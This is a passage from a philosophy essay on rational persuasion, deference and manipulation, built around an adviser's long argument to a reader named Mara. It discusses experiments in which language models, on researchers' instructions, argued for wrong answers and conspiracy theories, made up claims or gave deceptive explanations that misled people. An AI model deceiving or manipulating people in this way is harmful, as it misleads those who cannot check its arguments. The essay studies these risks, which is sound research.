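### Fluency, length and other cues

A listener may also be influenced by features of an argument or its presentation without deciding to trust anyone. McKenna describes the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that predicts how much effort people put into assessing a message. They tend to think harder when the subject matters to them, when they expect to justify their view and when they have time. Otherwise they tend to use quick rules, such as supporting whatever their party supports. Mara cares deeply about the subject and has a weekend for it, so the model predicts that she will try hard. But she cannot assess step 140 however hard she tries, and she may use a quick rule there without noticing.

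McKenna also warns that people may accept a message full of arguments for reasons other than those arguments, such as its fit with their political values. Their values may also lead them to give the arguments more weight than they otherwise would. If Mara accepts the conclusion because the prose sounds confident, the adviser has given her reasons but has not met Mitchell and Douglas's conditions for rational persuasion.

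Fluency is an especially tempting cue because people who speak fluently about a complicated subject usually know something about it. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, draws on the theory of epistemic vigilance, which holds that people watch for reasons to doubt what they hear while they work out what it means. They look for signs of incompetence, bad intentions, hesitation and inconsistency, and provisionally accept what they hear if they find none. Fluency usually gives them less reason to doubt. But a language model is as fluent when it is wrong as when it is right, so Maynard hypothesizes that people may become less vigilant with chatbots, even though the fluency is real and nobody is trying to deceive them.

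The same could happen with a very capable human adviser who can make a bad step read as smoothly as a good one. The sheer number of points in an argument may also impress people, and researchers have begun to measure this effect.

Relying on a cue can be rational. McKenna discusses Neil Levy's view that some nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, work by giving people evidence. An employer who automatically enrols new staff in a pension scheme is in effect recommending it, and staff who trust the employer have some reason to stay in. A picture of a fly, placed in a urinal to improve men's aim, is not a recommendation. Fluency, like automatic enrolment, can give people evidence, as long as fluent speakers tend to know what they are talking about.

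People often use cues without knowing it. Someone who defers to a doctor can usually name the doctor, and will think again if the doctor turns out to be a fraud. But Mara may think step 140 convinced her because it was right, when a well-written mistake would have convinced her just as much. Since she does not know that the writing influenced her, she has no reason to ask whether good writing is a reliable sign of truth in this case. It is therefore hard to say that she is assessing the step, even though her mind is doing something when she accepts it.

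### Deferring about how to live

Hardwig's examples are mostly about subjects such as cancer and physics. The adviser's conclusion is about what Mara should care about, and many philosophers think deference is more troubling about questions of that kind.

Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but comes to see that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable, and believes him when he says that eating meat is wrong. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know this, but says she lacks moral understanding, which would let her explain in her own words why it is wrong and work out what similar reasons imply in other cases. Hills thinks people need this understanding to do the right thing for the right reasons and to justify themselves to others.

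Mara would soon run into this problem. Suppose her brother needs money for an operation, and the same money would do more good for strangers. She has accepted that she should stop putting her family first, but this could mean either that her brother's needs count no more than a stranger's or only that they shouldn't always take priority. If she understood the argument, she could probably work out which it supports. Otherwise she has to ring the adviser, and again the next time she faces a choice like this.

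Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, a dissertation at the University of Washington, draws a related point from Sarah McGrath's distinction between opaque and transparent evidence. If an exam asks students to prove a statement, they have good evidence that it is true, because examiners rarely ask for proofs of false statements. This evidence is opaque because it does not show why the statement is true. A clear and accurate proof would be transparent evidence. Galley thinks opaque evidence is a poor basis for beliefs that shape who a person is, including beliefs about morality, family and career. In one example, Jillian's only reason for believing she should go to medical school is that her father believes it. He might be right, but she cannot reflect on her reasons for choosing this life because she has none of her own.

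The adviser's argument does not fit easily into either of McGrath's categories. In version A, it would be transparent evidence for someone who could follow every step. For Mara, the 60 steps she read closely may be transparent, but the rest are opaque.

Philosophers have replied to the case against moral deference in several ways. Paulina Sliwa, in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012), points out that people often ask friends for moral advice, and that this can be a sensible way to find out what to do. Someone going through a bitter divorce may be a poor judge of what is fair to the other person, and we would probably think better of them for listening to a level-headed friend. David Enoch, in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), argues that I should defer if another person's moral judgement is more reliable than mine and other people will suffer if I get it wrong. Insisting on working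 it out myself would put them at risk for the sake of my own understanding.

These replies are convincing when a decision is urgent and the listener knows whom to trust. They help Mara less, because she is changing how she will live for years and has time to try to understand why, and because she has no independent way of knowing that the adviser's moral judgement is better than hers. Enoch's argument also depends on who would suffer. Her brother may suffer if she defers and the adviser is wrong, while strangers may suffer if she refuses and the adviser is right.

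### Thinking that one has understood

If the adviser had said, "Trust me, you should stop putting your family first," Mara would have known she was being asked to trust someone, and would probably have wondered why she should. By giving her an argument as if she could judge it, the adviser draws her attention to the steps, which she is bad at assessing, and away from the adviser, whom she might be able to learn something about.

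If she then accepts the conclusion, she may believe she does so because she has seen that the argument is right. In version A, the conclusion is true, but her belief about why she accepts it is probably false. She would have accepted version D just as readily, so she depends on the adviser's honesty and skill to keep her from error.

Because of this mistake, Mara may keep her belief when she should reconsider it. Suppose she later learns that the adviser has often misled people. If she knew that she had deferred to the adviser, she would see that she had lost her main reason for believing the conclusion. But if she thinks that she understood the argument, she may decide that the news is irrelevant, since a good proof is still good when a liar writes it. She may also tell her neighbours that she has been through the whole argument and it works, and they may trust it more because they think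 she has checked it.

People often overestimate how well they understand things. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write out step by step how the devices worked, and then rate their understanding again. The ratings fell, presumably because people had discovered gaps they hadn't known about. Ratings of factual knowledge, such as the names of capital cities, fell much less. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth.

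*Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach et al., 2013) later found something similar with political policies. People who had to explain how a policy would work rated their understanding lower afterwards and took more moderate positions. Other researchers have since reproduced the fall in rated understanding but not the moderation. So making people notice that they do not understand something may not be enough to change their opinion of it.

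An experiment in Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb's *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016) is closer to Mara's situation. They told people about invented natural phenomena and said that scientists either had or had not explained them. People rated their own understanding higher when scientists supposedly had an explanation, even though nobody had told them what it was. This did not happen when the explanation was secret. People seem to count knowledge they could get from others partly as their own. Mara, who has the adviser's whole explanation on her desk, might be even more likely to do this.

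None of these experiments tested long arguments, so we cannot infer from them how often a listener follows an argument and wrongly believes she has understood it. But they help explain how Mara could sincerely believe she understood the argument and be mistaken. Asking her to explain it without looking at the text would probably reveal some of what she has missed. In version A, the adviser's warning that she cannot check the argument should also help, though people do not always remember warnings, especially about something that felt clear when they read it.

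### Deference and autonomy

If Mara defers without knowing it, the adviser may have made a decision that was hers to make. Terry Price makes a similar charge in general terms, and Galley tries to answer it. Price points out that someone using rational persuasion wants another person to accept a particular view, whereas a good teacher may only want students to think. If the other person accepts the view by deferring, the persuader has in effect made the decision for them.

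Galley's answer uses two versions of a story about Agnes, who wants her daughter Olivia to become a vegan. In the first, Agnes gives Olivia a large amount of scientific evidence. She doubts that Olivia will see why it supports giving up animal products altogether, but doesn't much mind as long as Olivia agrees. Galley says that Agnes is inviting "blunt deference" and is not engaged in rational persuasion, because a rational persuader expects the other person to appreciate how the reasons support the conclusion. In the second version, Agnes does want Olivia to appreciate the reasons, but refuses to listen to any objections. Galley calls this "subtle deference". Agnes has not taken away Olivia's autonomy, because Olivia can still think for herself, but she has what Galley calls an "authoritative air" and fails to treat her daughter as an equal who might have reasons of her own.

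If Olivia defers anyway, Galley does not blame the persuasion. Olivia may have deferred without her or her mother intending it. Or she may habitually believe whatever her mother wants her to believe, in which case her life is "ghostwritten" by her mother, to use Michael Garnett's image.

This answer protects rational persuasion partly by definition, since it excludes anyone who offers reasons without expecting the listener to appreciate them. The adviser knows that Mara cannot check the argument. If appreciating the reasons means seeing how all 200 steps support the conclusion, the adviser cannot expect it of her, and is in the same position as Agnes in the first story. This holds even in version A, where the adviser is honest and the argument is sound. If it is enough for Mara to appreciate some of the steps, the adviser may count as a rational persuader in every version. Galley doesn't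 say how much appreciation is enough, and with an argument this long, whether the adviser is a rational persuader depends almost entirely on that.

An adviser can remedy an authoritative air by listening to the other person, but this may not help Mara much either. Even if the adviser invites all her objections, takes each one seriously and replies at length, she may be no more able to assess the replies than the original argument. Hardwig thinks she should defer to the expert on a technical matter. Galley is much more reluctant to accept outside authority over how a person should live.

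Even if Mara did not think for herself on this occasion, she may still be able to. *Persuasion and Intellectual Autonomy* (McKenna, 2021) distinguishes autonomous deliberation on a particular occasion from intellectual autonomy, the capacity for it. Arthur Beckman, whom McKenna discusses, describes autonomous deliberation as free from interference such as deception, framing and the omission of crucial information. By this standard, the adviser in version C interferes with Mara's deliberation by leaving out her brother. But McKenna argues that interfering with someone's thinking once need not damage their capacity to think. It might even help, for instance if a message about climate change is framed so that people who would normally dismiss the evidence are willing to consider it.

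Giving someone good arguments can also interfere with their deliberation. McKenna takes an example from George Tsai, in which a father bombards his daughter Claire with arguments for going to law school instead of studying philosophy. Claire is still trying to work out what she wants, and the pressure of hearing the arguments from her father is hard to separate from the force of the arguments themselves. McKenna concludes that he fails to respect her autonomy, even though it would not be irrational for her to agree with him. So a listener's good reasoning does not show that the speaker has treated her well.

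Repeated interference is more worrying. McKenna discusses Evan Riley's argument that an occasional nudge does little harm, but that constant nudging may keep people from ever learning to reason critically. Riley's worry applies only partly to Mara, because an argument at least gives her something to think about. If the adviser brought her a new 200-step argument every week, she would get plenty of practice at reading steps, but she might lose the habit of looking for considerations the adviser had not mentioned, such as her brother.

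## Can listeners tell sound from unsound arguments they cannot check?

Mara accepts the adviser's argument in version A, where it is sound, and would accept it just as readily in version D, where it is unsound. Most listeners probably do a little better with most arguments, because even someone who cannot check an argument may notice that something is wrong with it. The better they can tell sound arguments from unsound ones, the more they learn from finding an argument convincing.

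### Two acceptance rates

Discrimination is a listener's tendency to accept sound arguments more often than unsound ones. To describe it, let *s* be the probability that a listener accepts a sound argument, and *u* the probability that they accept an unsound one. Let *p* be the probability, before the listener examines an argument, that it is sound. This depends mostly on where the argument came from.

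The probability that an argument is sound and the listener accepts it is *ps*. The probability that it is unsound and the listener accepts it anyway is (1 − *p*)*u*. Adding these gives the probability that the listener accepts it at all, so the chance that an accepted argument is sound is

P(sound | accepted) = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*u*).

Suppose half of the adviser's arguments are sound, and Mara accepts 90 per cent of the sound ones and 90 per cent of the unsound ones. Out of 100 arguments, she accepts 45 sound ones and 45 unsound ones, so an argument she has accepted has a 0.5 chance of being sound, the same as before she read it. If she accepted only 30 per cent of the unsound ones, she would accept 45 sound arguments and 15 unsound ones, and the chance would rise to 0.75.

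For a given *p*, the share of accepted arguments that are bad depends only on the ratio of *s* to *u*. If Mara became more suspicious and accepted only 30 per cent of good and bad arguments alike, she would accept fewer bad arguments, but half of those she accepted would still be bad. According to *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026), people who know or suspect that an AI is involved in a debate are more critical of the arguments. This helps them tell good arguments from bad only if they become more critical of the bad ones in particular.

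When *s* and *u* are equal, the formula reduces to *p*. If 95 per cent of the adviser's arguments were sound, Mara would be right to trust them, but only because of that record. She could have deferred to the adviser without spending the weekend on the argument.

### Checking a sample of the steps

Sound arguments are harder to tell from unsound ones when they are long, even if the adviser is honest and the reader never misjudges a step. If an argument has 200 steps and the adviser gets each one right 99.5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole argument will be free of mistakes only about 37 per cent of the time (0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

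A listener who examines 20 of the 200 steps at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding a single flaw. If all 20 are right, the argument is sound only if the other 180 are right too, and the probability of that is about 41 per cent, up from 37 per cent before the check. If Mara read 60 steps closely, she had a 30 per cent chance of catching a single flaw, and finding none would raise the probability that the argument is sound to about 50 per cent.

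These figures hold only if she would recognise a bad step when she read it. In version D she might read step 140 three times and still miss the change of meaning. Checking a random sample is also a poor defence against an adviser who plants a flaw, since the flaw can go in a step that will look right to her.

The figures are too pessimistic for arguments that do not form a chain. If ten separate considerations support a conclusion and one of them is false, the other nine may be enough. A listener can also sometimes judge the conclusion without checking the steps, as schoolchildren do when they reject the proof that 2 = 1 because they already know that the two numbers are different.

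### Quizzes and conspiracy theories

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) came close to measuring both rates in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Participants took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question, and earned money for correct answers. During the quiz, some chatted with another participant and others with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. For each question, a random draw determined whether the partner had to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human partners earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they had argued for. The quiz takers knew that their partner's input might or might not be helpful, and the rules barred them from searching the web.

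The quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for 88.6 per cent of the time when it was right and 45.7 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1 and 35.4 per cent. Persuaders were equally likely to argue for right and wrong answers, so *p* is 0.5, and the formula gives 0.66 for Claude and 0.71 for the humans. People followed Claude more often than they followed human persuaders, whether it was right or wrong, so their agreement with it was slightly weaker evidence that they had the right answer.

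Even 0.66 may overstate how well the quiz takers judged the arguments, because they already knew some of the answers. Someone who ignored the chat and got 70 per cent of the questions right would agree with a truthful persuader 70 per cent of the time and with a deceptive one 30 per cent of the time, which gives 0.7 without any judging of arguments.

In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the listeners had less knowledge to draw on. The researchers had 2,724 Americans each choose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with GPT-4o, a language model instructed to argue for or against it. In the first of three experiments, which used a version of the model without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.7 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued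 against. The rise and fall did not differ statistically significantly in size. People also rated the arguments for the conspiracies as stronger than those against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5).

Some conspiracy theories are true, as Costello and colleagues point out, and an argument against a false one can still be unsound. But the model's factual claims were more accurate when it argued against the theories, so people with good discrimination should have moved further when it argued against them than when it argued for them. Belief shifted by 40 points or more in 16 per cent of those who heard arguments against their theory, and in 8 per cent of those who heard arguments for it. If accepting an argument means moving that far, and the arguments against stand in for the sound ones, the formula gives 0.67 for *p* = 0.5. Part of this difference may be due to the scale, because people started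 at about 55 on average and had more room to fall than to rise. Smaller shifts were more common in favour of the conspiracies, so how well people discriminated depends a good deal on how large a shift counts as accepting.

The value of *u* can even be higher than *s*. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which deceptive explanations from an AI changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did. This is perhaps not very surprising, since a speaker who doesn't have to tell the truth has more to choose from. When *u* is higher than *s*, being convinced gives a listener a small reason for doubt.

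### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) probably covers the largest capability gap tested so far. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, usually for about 15 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change with that among people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

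The AI did better than every group of human persuaders, though the researchers had sought out good ones. They ran a tournament among 1,154 members of an online panel and invited roughly the best tenth. They recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, let them choose the issues, and paid them for about eight hours of research. Most of the debaters came back for coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The researchers also recruited professional canvassers and offered cash prizes of up to £1,000.

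| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online panel | 132 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | 56 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, the AI also persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than did canvassers who had raised money for such causes professionally.

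The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

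This is good evidence that the AI's advantage came from how much it could say. It is not good evidence that the claims themselves were responsible, because the limit cut length, speed and the number of claims together, and the 89 per cent is a correlation between group averages.

The listeners seem to have been unable to tell which claims were true. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues also asked people whether their partner had lied or made things up, and compared the answers with the share of the partner's claims that an automated fact-checker found inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who heard more inaccurate claims were just as likely to feel they had learned a lot.

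An argument that relies on a false claim has a false premise, so *u* was probably close to *s* for arguments that are unsound because of their premises. The experiments are weaker evidence about faulty steps like the one in version D. They also don't show that people ended up with the wrong opinion, since someone can hold a sensible view about a policy after hearing bad statistics in its favour.

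Most of the effect had worn off by September 2026, when 2,782 people rated their attitudes again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. On the £1 donations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect four and a half months later. The AI's effect on attitudes did not fade faster than the humans', which is some evidence that people thought about the AI's messages about as much as they thought about the debaters'. Hackenburg and colleagues had thought that the AI's long, fast messages might leave people less chance to evaluate them, and attitudes that people form without much evaluation tend to fade sooner.

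One possible reason more claims persuade people more is that each adds a little to the case. Another is that a speaker who makes 37 claims is more likely to hit on the one that matters to a particular listener. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without giving much weight to any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data cannot separate these explanations, but whether the listeners were using their reason depends heavily on which of them are correct.

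### More claims, less accuracy

An earlier and larger study had already linked persuasiveness to the number of claims a model makes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Of the eight persuasive strategies they tried, telling a model to give facts and evidence worked best, and made it 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. The number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, and 75 per cent among models that AI companies, rather than the researchers, had trained for conversation.

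About 81 per cent of claims were accurate. In the most persuasive settings, however, models made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7 per cent of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0 per cent. Falsehoods may be persuasive, or a model that makes more claims may run out of true ones. To test the first explanation, the researchers told one model to make things up. It made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive, so the inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making more claims.

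These listeners found false claims about as persuasive as true ones. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* treats the success of facts and evidence as good news, and it is certainly better than finding that flattery works best. People responded to what looked like evidence, as we would want them to if it usually was evidence, but whether it is depends on the speaker. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. The instruction protected people from bad arguments that they had shown little sign of being able to detect.

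### Refusing to be moved

A listener who cannot tell sound arguments from unsound ones could decide to stop letting arguments change their mind. The best-known defence of this is *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), a blog post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. A friend in business had complained that job applicants lacked "the basic skill of believing arguments," and Alexander replies that many people are right to lack it. As a young reader of pseudohistory, Alexander found Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient chronology obviously correct, then the rebuttals, then the replies to the rebuttals. Alexander argues that someone who finds false arguments about ancient history as convincing as true ones learns nothing from being convinced, and should keep their earlier beliefs.

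This is the case in which *s* equals *u*, so a listener is right to give no weight to how convincing an argument is, but should still consider where it came from. If 95 per cent of a source's arguments are sound, a listener who rejects them all will reject 95 sound arguments to avoid five bad ones. Alexander effectively accepts this, and sides with professional historians over Velikovsky because of who they are.

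The policy protects bad beliefs as well as good ones. Someone who grew up in a cult could use it to ignore every argument for leaving. It is also easy to abuse, since people are more likely to remember that arguments are unreliable when they dislike the conclusion. Ancient history is unusually hard for an amateur, whereas in everyday life people often find out whether an argument was good, for instance when the boiler breaks down again, and can learn which kinds of argument to trust.

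Mara could refuse to be moved and go on putting her family and neighbours first, but that would not be a neutral choice, because she probably never checked an argument for that priority either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises a wider concern about refusal, that people may become stubborn in response to persuasive AI and so lose much of the help AI could give them in reasoning well.

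### Arguments one cannot fault

Alexander's listener refuses to be persuaded because being convinced carries no information. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, gives a different reason for refusing, which concerns listeners who already know that the conclusion is false.

Zeno's arguments that nothing moves illustrate the idea most clearly. Most people cannot say where these arguments go wrong, but they know that things move, so they know the arguments are misleading. That is normally a decisive reason not to be persuaded. People should act on what they know, so they should disregard a misleading argument even if every step seems compelling and they have spent a long time looking for the mistake. Fantl applies this to controversial subjects too, such as vaccines and who shot John F. Kennedy.

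A worrying version of this reasoning is the dogmatism paradox, due to Saul Kripke and Gilbert Harman. Any evidence against a true belief is misleading, so it seems that someone who knows something may ignore all future evidence against it. That would seem closed-minded. Harman answered that new evidence can destroy a person's knowledge, and with it the right to ignore the evidence. Fantl accepts that this happens, but denies that it always does.

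Fantl thinks that amateurs can often keep their knowledge more easily than experts. An amateur who finds no flaw in a sophisticated argument shouldn't be surprised, because they would probably have found none even if it had one. The formula shows why this is plausible, if accepting an argument means finding no flaw in it. Suppose an amateur and an expert both give an argument against their view a 5 per cent chance of being sound. Both would accept a sound argument 90 per cent of the time, but the amateur would also accept an unsound one 90 per cent of the time, and the expert only 10 per cent. If neither finds a flaw, the amateur should stay at 5 per cent, while the expert should go up to about 32 per cent.

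The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, the 2018 book that Fantl is summarising, objects that being an amateur also gives a person reason to doubt their existing beliefs. If bad arguments about the climate would convince me, I should also doubt the arguments that gave me my present view of it. Fantl replies that the two sets of arguments can rest on different kinds of evidence, and that laypeople have very strong support for many beliefs outside their expertise, such as that the earth goes round the sun. The reviewer thinks this support comes from knowing what the experts believe. That seems right for most of the examples, and it would explain why an amateur can safely ignore a clever argument about vaccines but not one about something the experts have never considered.

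The reviewer also imagines an amateur and an expert who know the same thing and then meet an apparently flawless argument against it. On Fantl's view, the expert loses this knowledge while the amateur, who understands less, keeps it. Fantl can soften this a little, because an amateur who hears that the expert can't find a flaw has a new reason for doubt. But then the amateur can avoid that doubt by not asking the expert. Fantl accepts that if a large number of historians said on television that George Washington was not the first US president, their testimony would destroy a viewer's knowledge that he was. The reviewer points out that, on Fantl's principles, a viewer who knows such a programme is coming should change the channel.

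People may also think they know when they don't. Fantl answers that any rule can be misapplied. An unloaded gun is safe to fire, even though someone who wrongly thinks a gun is unloaded may kill somebody. This is a fair defence of the principle, but it does little to help people tell whether they actually know.

Mara is in this position. In version A the conclusion is true, so she cannot know that it is false, and Fantl's principle does not allow her to ignore the argument. In version D the conclusion may be false, and if she knows that it is, the principle allows her to ignore the argument. But she cannot tell the two versions apart, and her old belief may feel equally certain in both.

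### If convincing arguments become cheap

Alexander and Fantl write about listeners who occasionally meet a bad argument, while Deller (2026), in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, considers what happens if they meet bad arguments constantly. Deller argues that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes and may well not be reliably truthful. Highly persuasive arguments would then be so common that people would lose their warrant for beliefs they form through argument.

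They would lose it through what philosophers call undercutting defeat, which removes the support for a belief without being evidence that the belief is false. If a thermometer reads 20 degrees and I learn that it always reads 20, I no longer have any reason to think the room is at 20, but I haven't gained a reason to think it is at some other temperature. In the same way, learning that a machine could have made a false conclusion look equally convincing doesn't show that a conclusion is false.

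Persuasive AI raises *u* in the formula. A reader with *p* = 0.5, *s* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.3 can be 75 per cent confident that an argument they accept is sound. If bad arguments become persuasive enough to raise *u* to 0.9, that confidence should fall to 50 per cent, even though the reader is as careful as ever. If bad arguments also become more numerous, so that only a fifth of those in circulation are sound, it should fall to 20 per cent.

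The loss is probably smaller than this where people can tell who made an argument. They know that an AI didn't write a book from 1985, and a source with a good record still has a high *p*. People should also still be able to trust short arguments, because they can check three lines however persuasive the author is. Deller's case against trusting arguments is itself an argument, but readers can accept it without undermining it if they can check it.

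The experiments do not yet show anything as bad as Deller fears. In the quiz, replacing a human persuader with Claude lowered the figure only from 0.71 to 0.66, though newer models may lower it further. Costello and colleagues found that false beliefs were easy to correct. When participants who had heard arguments for a conspiracy theory learned that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims, their belief fell by 17.7 points, to below its level before the first conversation. This is reassuring about people's willingness to change their minds, but less so about their ability to tell sound arguments from unsound ones. They moved in whichever direction the latest conversation pushed them, although they had also been told, correctly, that the earlier one was deceptive.

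McKenna argues in *Sophistry on Steroids?* that some worries about persuasive AI are overblown. McKenna's main concern is that a few powerful actors will come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people use to discuss moral and political questions. That could happen even if all those arguments were sound.

### Unreliable or bypassed?

If Mara accepts the adviser's sound and unsound arguments equally often, the adviser may seem to have bypassed her reason, since much of the purpose of reason is to tell good arguments from bad.

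But the two rates describe only the results of Mara's thinking, and whether the argument bypassed her reason depends on how she reached them. Her thinking can respond to an argument and still be a poor guide to whether it is sound. She would have stopped if step 30 had said that her brother was a stranger to her, or if the conclusion had been about fishing quotas. Her acceptance therefore depends on what the argument says, but not on the difference between version A and version D, because she cannot see it.

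*u* also depends on who writes the arguments. Mara might reject nine in ten of the bad arguments in her local paper and only one in ten of the adviser's, though she reads both the same way. If a high *u* were enough for bypassing, an arguer whose mistakes looked right would bypass her reason, even if the mistakes were honest and she had thought hard about every line.

Good discrimination does not show that someone is reasoning. Suppose that all the careful journals in a country use an old-fashioned typeface and all the careless ones use a modern one. A reader who believes whatever is printed in the old typeface, just because it is soothing, will have a high *s* and a low *u* without assessing anything.

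Better evidence of bypassing would be listeners accepting an argument just as readily when its content changed in ways they could easily notice. Nobody seems to have tested this with the AI persuaders, but researchers could easily do so by replacing half of the AI's 37 claims with true but irrelevant ones of the same length and tone. If people's opinions moved just as far, they would be responding mostly to the number of claims and very little to their content. If their opinions moved less, they must have given some weight to what the claims said, even if they could not tell which were true.

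The evidence so far leans towards the view that listeners do reason about these arguments, but unreliably. Liu and colleagues found that quiz takers followed Claude less as the quiz went on, which suggests they were keeping track of how far to trust it. In the *Levers* experiments, facts and evidence persuaded people more than stories or moral appeals did. Neither result rules out that people were partly just counting claims, and some people may count claims while others weigh them.

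In version A, the adviser does not subvert Mara's reason, because subverting it would mean stopping it from doing its work, and it was never able to tell good arguments of this kind from bad ones. A defender of the bypassing view could argue that the adviser does subvert her reason, since reason that cannot tell them apart is failing at its job. But the adviser did not cause that failure, just as handing a page of small print to someone with poor eyesight does not damage their eyes. Version D is different because the adviser plants a flaw that Mara will not see, like a writer who chooses small print to hide a clause.

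An arguer can also make a listener worse at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. Someone who might have caught a mistake in a 54-word message may miss it in a 294-word one that arrives a second after their last reply. The AI became less persuasive when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages. The faster pace may have been interfering with people's judgement, or the AI may just have been making fewer points after the change. Pace doesn't explain Mara's case, because she had a whole weekend and could reread any step.

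## Can an accurate argument be manipulative?

If the adviser plants the faulty step in version D of Mara's case, most people would readily call it manipulation. Versions B and C are harder to judge because every premise is true and every step follows. If the adviser manipulates Mara in either of them, an accurate argument can be manipulative, and bad logic or false premises can't be the reason.

### Reasons as levers

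Claudia Mills observed that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers." A manipulator only wants to know whether a reason will move the listener, whereas an honest arguer asks if it supports the conclusion. Mills added that a bad reason may work as well as a good one, or better, and concluded that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones.

Gorin replies that the observation does not support the conclusion. Someone who cares only about what works will use a good reason whenever it works better, and in those cases has nothing to disguise. This probably happens quite often, since a well-informed listener may see through anything else.

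But even if manipulators often use good reasons, they may not be manipulating anyone when they do. A thief who pays for a newspaper has not stolen it, even if he would have taken it if nobody had been looking. Gorin therefore needs cases in which the listener reasons well and still seems to be manipulated.

In the first, Lucrative Suicide, Jacques believes that without God life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. But he believes in God, so he wants to live. His cousin James, who will inherit money when Jacques dies, shows him the strongest arguments he can find against God's existence. Jacques reflects on them, accepts them and kills himself. Gorin uses this case against the narrow definition of subversion, which holds that the function of reason is to help people achieve their own ends given what they already believe. James does not frighten Jacques or exploit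 a bias, and Jacques does what follows from his beliefs and values.

A defender of the bypassing view can move to the wide definition and say that James exploited a mistake, since Jacques was wrong to think that a life without God is not worth living. The defender can also deny that James manipulated Jacques. Suppose a friend with nothing to gain, who knew nothing of Jacques's views about meaning, had given him the same arguments with the same result. Nobody would accuse the friend of manipulation, although Jacques's reasoning would have been the same. On this view, James did something monstrous by trying to bring about his cousin's death for money, but he did not manipulate him. The position is consistent, though many people will find it harder to believe than the claim that he did.

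### Sound arguments as part of a plan

Gorin's other two cases are meant to challenge the wide definition, which says that manipulators subvert reason by hindering it from guiding people towards what they really have reason to do. In Trust Me, the speaker plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, the speaker spends those months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and true claims that you can easily verify, and criticising other people for lying. Then the speaker has to leave the country for good and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks that if you found the plan in the speaker's journal a year later, you could reasonably conclude that the speaker had been manipulating you all along. Yet you had good reason to trust the speaker, who had told you the truth.

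The defender can reply that the manipulation was in the hidden plan. The speaker staged two months of honesty so that you would wrongly infer an honest character. Your trust did you no harm, but only because the speaker had to leave. People who reach a true conclusion through a faulty step are similarly lucky, and under the wide definition that step may still have impaired their reason.

This reply works well for your trust in the speaker, but it is less clear what to say about the sound arguments. If the speaker proved to you in the third week that your mortgage was a bad deal, you learned something true, and for good reasons. Gorin would say that if you then changed your mortgage, your choice was partly a product of manipulation, which is true in the sense that the speaker would not otherwise have helped you. But it seems more accurate to say that the speaker used the proof to manipulate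 you into trusting them, rather than into changing your mortgage.

In Gorin's example Global Warming, a candidate named Green runs for president only to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she would lose if she made this central to her campaign, so she asks polling experts what voters care about, adopts the most popular policies on everything else whether or not she agrees with them, and argues for them persuasively. She wins and begins to carry out climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular policies might also be right, in which case people who voted for her because of them had good reason to.

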